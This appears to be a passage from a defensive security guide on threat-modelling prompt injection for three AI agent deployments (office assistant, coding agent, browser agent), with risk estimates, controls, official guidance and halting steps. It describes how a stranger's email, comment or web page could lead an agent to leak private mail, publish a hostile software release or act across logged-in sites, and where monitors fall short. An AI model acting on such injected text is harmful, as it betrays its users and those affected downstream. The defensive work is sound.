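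A company can get a more relevant number from its own records. It could take a random sample of last month's outside email, extract the text as the agent would receive it, and have people check for instructions aimed at an assistant. If a sample of 3,000 emails contains no attack, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one attack per 1,000 emails. This calculation is more reliable than the one for the browser scenarios because the company can draw emails at random. However, the limit describes last month's email, and one new campaign could quickly make it out of date.

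### Combining exposure and success

At a hypothetical company, a support agent reads 50,000 emails from outsiders a year. The team assumes that one in 10,000 contains an attack meant for an AI agent, and that 2% of the attacks the agent reads succeed.

1. The agent reads 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 attacks in a year.
2. The expected number of successful attacks is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.
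3. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^5, or about 9.6%.

Suppose one person targets this company with 100 more attacks. The agent now reads 105, and the same formula gives a chance of about 88% that at least one succeeds. This is probably too high, for the same reason that the formula was wrong about Opus 4.6. The 100 emails come from one person with a limited number of ideas, and the agent may resist all of them. But this attacker has studied the company, so a single well-prepared email may have more than a 2% chance of succeeding.

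The estimate is only a rough guide because both of its inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The expected number of successes would be 0.001 a year if both were ten times too high, and 10 a year if both were ten times too low. That range is too wide for the company to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Attacks on different agents may not be independent either. If the company gives the same assistant to 1,000 employees and an attacker sends all of them the same email, an attack that works on one assistant will probably work on many. At a 2% success rate, the average is 20 compromised assistants, but the actual number is more likely to be zero or much larger than 20. A company that could handle 20 separate incidents might not be able to handle several hundred in one morning.

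The calculation is more useful for comparing changes. Switching to a model against which attacks succeed half as often halves the expected number of successes, and so does having the agent read half as much outside mail. Removing the agent's ability to send data to unknown addresses doesn't change the number of successful injections, but it makes most of them far less harmful, and this benefit doesn't depend on either guess. The company may reasonably accept an estimate of one success in ten years if the worst outcome is a misleading summary, but the same estimate is a reason to close the attack path if a success could mean losing every customer's records.

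## Threat models for three deployments

The three threat models below are for fictional deployments and have the same six parts: inputs and writers, out-of-band information, sinks, unacceptable paths, controls, and remaining risk. An unacceptable path is a route from a stranger's text to a harmful action that the company won't leave to the LLM's judgement. Each threat model also names who accepts the remaining risk.

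### The office assistant

This model adds six sinks to the assistant's inventory, in which strangers can write to seven of the ten channels.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and writers | The ten channels in the inventory |
| Out-of-band information | Requests the user types, the mail server's record of which account sent each email, approvals in the purchasing system |
| Sinks | Sending email, sending calendar invitations, searching the web, displaying answers, writing to shared files, saving to memory |
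| Unacceptable paths | Outside text sends company data to someone the user hasn't approved, changes a payment, or becomes a standing instruction |
| Controls | Approval before sending, no outside images or links in answers, web searches in a separate session, a private folder for drafts, memory that only the user can write to |
| Remaining risk | A misleading summary, or a bad message that the user approves |
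| Who accepts it | The head of the department whose mail the assistant reads |

The control on memory takes the least effort to apply. It removes one action and one channel that strangers can write to, leaving six channels and five actions, or 30 pairs to check instead of 42.

The assistant drafts emails and invitations, and the user sends them after seeing the recipients and the full text. Invitations need this review as much as emails do, because their descriptions can also leak data. Web searches run in a session that has the user's typed question but no mail or files, so the assistant can't look up a company mentioned in an email unless the user types its name.

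*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, suggests giving agents separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". Here, the session that reads mail would have no sending tool. It would pass a recipient, a subject and a text to a second component, which would send the message once the user approves. As with the dual LLM pattern, a stranger can still influence what the draft says.

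The guidance also gives two examples of permissions that are too broad: an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings. The office assistant should have only the access of the employee using it.

The assistant has no access to payments. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

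### The coding agent

This agent sorts issues, reviews pull requests and runs tests for a public software package. It also holds a credential that can publish new versions, so it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and writers | Issues, comments and pull requests (anyone with an account), test output (whoever wrote the code under test), dependencies (their maintainers), rules files (the maintainers, and contributors if the agent opens their version of the project) |
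| Out-of-band information | The platform's record of who posted what, and a maintainer's approval of an exact version of the code |
| Sinks | Publishing a release, merging code, running commands, posting public comments, leaving files for a later job |
| Unacceptable paths | Anything an outsider wrote leads to a release without a maintainer's approval, or exposes a credential |
| Controls | Separate jobs, a release credential that the agent never holds, tests in a sandbox |
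| Remaining risk | A maintainer approves hostile code that looks harmless, or the agent sorts an issue wrongly |
| Who accepts it | The company's head of product security, or the maintainers of a volunteer project |

Test output is an input that is easy to overlook. A contributor can write tests that print any text, and an agent that reads the log to find out why a test failed reads that text too.

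The worst attack path runs from a stranger's comment to a new release, which reaches everyone who installs the package. Withdrawing the release doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. The maintainers can close this path by splitting the work into three jobs, and a warning in the agent's prompt isn't enough protection.

1. The triage job reads issues and comments. Its credential can add labels and post replies in this one repository.
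2. The test job runs contributors' code in a fresh sandbox, with no credentials and no network access except to approved package sources.
3. The release job is ordinary software with no language model. It starts when a maintainer approves a particular version of the code, and it gets a credential that expires when the job ends.

ASD's ACSC recommends short-lived credentials of this kind, issued only when a privileged action needs them. In its support-desk scenario, the system checks permissions at start-up and then reuses the stored result, so an attacker who takes over one component can use functions that should have needed a new check for each request. To avoid the same weakness, the release job should confirm when it publishes that the approval still matches the code.

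According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 includes another way to protect credentials. A proxy, a program that passes requests on, can add the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. This stops the agent from leaking the credential but not from using it. If the proxy accepted a publish request from the triage job, a stranger could publish a release without learning the credential. The proxy therefore has to refuse that request.

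Files that pass between jobs can undo the separation. If the test job saves a package and the release job later includes it, a contributor's code has reached the release by another route. The release job should start from a clean machine and build only from the approved version. This slows releases, and an urgent security fix must wait until a maintainer is available.

Most of the harm from a bad release would fall on the package's users, who had no say in whether to use an agent. That is a good reason to set a stricter standard than for a tool that can hurt only its owner.

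### The browser agent

This agent works in an employee's browser, which is logged in to webmail, a customer database, a code-hosting site and a few shops.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and writers | Every page the agent opens, including adverts and comments (their authors), messages in the user's accounts (their senders), anything visible in the agent's tabs, other browser extensions that can start tasks |
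| Out-of-band information | The task the user types, the browser's record of which site a page came from, a click on the browser's own confirmation, the company's list of permitted sites |
| Sinks | Clicking and typing wherever the user is logged in, sending messages, buying, changing account settings, giving another application access, opening web addresses |
| Unacceptable paths | Text on one site leads to action on a site unrelated to the task, or any page causes a payment or a change to security settings without the user's confirmation |
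| Controls | A separate browser profile, a list of permitted sites, confirmations, a check on each action |
| Remaining risk | The wrong action on a site that the task does involve |
| Who accepts it | The employer, for work tasks |

#### Site restrictions

Google's design for its browser agent limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites for each session. The agent may read from sites on the first list, and may also click and type on sites on the second. A component that never receives untrusted web content decides which sites go on each list, and the browser can withhold content from all other sites, such as an advert in a frame on the page. The first release had only the second list, so a team should check which parts of the design its version enforces.

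These limits work well against attacks that cross from one site to another, but are much less useful when the hostile text and the harmful action are on the same site. In webmail, for example, the site that displays a stranger's message also has the "send" button, and a user who wants help with email has to let the agent both read and write there.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. The critic should detect an email the user didn't ask for, but it is unlikely to detect a false statement in a reply to the right person.

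#### Confirmations

Chrome asks the user to confirm before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". The threat model should record the fixed list as a firm boundary and the pause as something that will usually happen.

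Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the first, the user approves each action or, in an older version of the side panel, a plan that names the sites the agent will use. In the second, software reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The third, "Skip all approvals", has no automatic check. It was previously called "Act without asking", and it is the setting that made the browser-extension flaw worse. Even on a site the user has marked as always allowed, the agent must ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

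The permissions guide forbids purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions in every mode. It doesn't explain whether software or the model's training enforces each rule. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists purchases among the actions users remain responsible for. It also forbids entering sensitive data, which the permissions guide allows with the user's consent. A company that relies on one of these rules should test it on a dummy account.

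Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, and company administrators can restrict the agent to approved sites. The agent also supports a password manager that fills in logins without showing the password to the model. As with the proxy, this protects the password, but the agent can still use the account once logged in.

The safety guide strongly advises against using the agent on work accounts with sensitive company data. Taken literally, this rules out the customer database and probably the webmail, which may be the main reasons the employee wanted the agent. A company that goes ahead anyway should record who made that decision. Anthropic holds the user responsible for everything the agent does in the browser, so the company also needs to tell employees whether it will support them when something goes wrong.

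### One comment, three agents

Suppose a stranger posts a comment on the company's public software project, with text meant to influence any agent that reads it.

| Agent | How it reads the comment | Worst result without the controls | Worst result with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | In a notification email | It sends private mail to the stranger | The user approves a misleading draft |
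| Coding agent | Directly, as soon as the stranger posts it | It publishes a hostile release to every user of the package | It gives the issue a wrong label or posts a bad reply |
| Browser agent | On the page, when the employee asks for a summary of the discussion | It acts as the employee on any site where they are logged in | It posts or changes something on the code-hosting site |

The comment is equally untrustworthy in all three cases, so the writer column alone can't show which agent needs the most protection. The agents also differ in how soon they might act on the comment. The coding agent may do so within seconds, with nobody watching, while the browser agent reads it only if its user opens that page.

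The last row also shows a problem that three separate reviews would miss. If the employee is a maintainer, the browser agent can click the approval button that starts a release. The coding agent's threat model treats that click as out-of-band information, which is correct only if no agent can click the button. The company could remove the code-hosting site from the browser agent's permitted list, or require the maintainer to touch a physical security key for each release. The purchasing system's approvals need the same protection.

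### What official guidance asks

The UK's NCSC has published advice on this subject at least three times in a year. David C's December 2025 post has four steps.

1. Make sure that developers, security teams and risk owners know about prompt injection.
2. Design the system so that ordinary software limits what the model can do.
3. Make attacks harder, for example by marking outside data, and distrust any product that claims to stop them.
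4. Log enough to notice an attack, possibly including everything the model receives and produces.

In May 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to start small, threat-model the deployment and have an incident plan that covers agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Under the interim advice from August, a deployer should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs and write down any "red lines" it must not cross. The deployer should then run the agent in a sandbox, block network access by default, give each agent its own identity, and be able to halt it immediately. The NCSC also warns that an agent may lose important constraints when it shortens a long history, so the deployer may need to repeat instructions.

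Turner describes the NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions, which runs from unrestricted access to no outside network, with the model running locally. A browser agent for the open web can't meet the strictest level, and neither can an assistant that sends email, so both have to rely more on the other controls. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

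The six-agency guidance, also from May 2026, covers design, development, deployment and operation. Three of its recommendations matter particularly for these threat models:

- the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in it
- agents can't change their own privileges or write to the logs
- a company expands an agent's access in stages and reduces it again after failures.

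The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Handling a real mailbox would rarely qualify, and using a credential that can publish software certainly wouldn't. All three deployments, as originally designed, therefore depart from the advice. After the split, the coding agent comes closest to complying, because the job that reads strangers' text can do little more than label and reply.

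*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten practices for preventing, detecting and recovering from incidents with highly capable agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but may also apply to deployers. The document calls these systems "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

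Its definition of a control incident covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so the definition doesn't treat them as the primary cause of such an incident. That makes sense for studying how models misbehave on their own, but a company that copied the definition into its response plan would leave out the attacks this kind of threat model is about. Staff also won't know at first whether hostile text caused a strange action, so one plan should cover both attacks and uninstructed misbehaviour.

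None of this guidance is binding in itself. The October practices are explicitly voluntary, NSA only encourages organisations to adopt the six-agency guidance, and CISA (2026) describes its contents as recommendations. A customer's contract could still require a company to follow any of it. More detailed US guidelines may come from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS), a project to adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI. Its proposed use cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems, but NIST has not yet posted a draft for either.

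### When the threat model is out of date

A small change to an agent can open a path that didn't exist when the team wrote the model.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new connector, such as a link to the ticket system | Who can write to the connected system, and what private data it adds |
| A new tool | Every channel that strangers can write to, paired with the new action |
| A memory feature | Whether text from one session can affect a later one |
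| A new model | Test results for this kind of agent, and any prompt wording that the controls depend on |
| A new group of writers, such as guests on the shared drive | The trust level of that channel and of everything the agent derives from it |

Suppliers can make such changes without asking. Anthropic has been moving Claude in Chrome users from the older side panel to a new one, one subscription tier at a time. The old panel could show a plan and restrict the agent to the sites in it. The new panel makes no plan and, by default, reviews actions automatically. A threat model that listed plan approval as a control would have become wrong the day the new panel arrived, even though the company using the agent had changed nothing.

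The clearest sign that the threat model was wrong from the start is an action that no user request explains, such as a search of the finance folder during a task about travel. Another is text in the logs from a channel missing from the inventory. Failed tool calls also deserve attention because, as David C points out, attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early attempts may show up as errors. Anthropic tells users to stop the task if the agent brings up unrelated topics, opens unexpected sites or asks for sensitive information.

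When one of these signs appears, the company should halt the agent before investigating. The NCSC advises that halting it may require cutting its network access and its connection to the model, as well as stopping the program. NIST, NSA and CISA add that the company should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. The NCSC also suggests running a new agent only during office hours at first, which makes it more likely that somebody will be there to halt it.

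### Questions for a reviewer

1. Take the log of one recent session. Does every piece of text in the context window have a row in the inventory?
2. Does each entry for writers name a group of people, and is it clear how someone joins that group?
3. Could an outsider, or another of the company's agents, produce anything that the model lists as out-of-band?
4. Do the sinks include images, link previews, search queries and saved notes?
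5. If the language model did exactly what an attacker wanted, what would stop each unacceptable path? Training and prompt wording don't count.
6. Has anyone tested those controls? This doesn't require a successful injection, because a test program can request the forbidden action directly and confirm that the software refuses it.
7. Which controls are a supplier's default settings, and how would the company learn that one had changed?
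8. What does a person see when the agent asks for approval, and how many such requests do they get in a day?
9. Which useful tasks do the controls prevent? If the team can't name any, the controls may not be restricting much.
10. Does the person who accepts the remaining risk have the authority to switch the agent off?
11. How long does it take to halt the agent, and when did someone last try?
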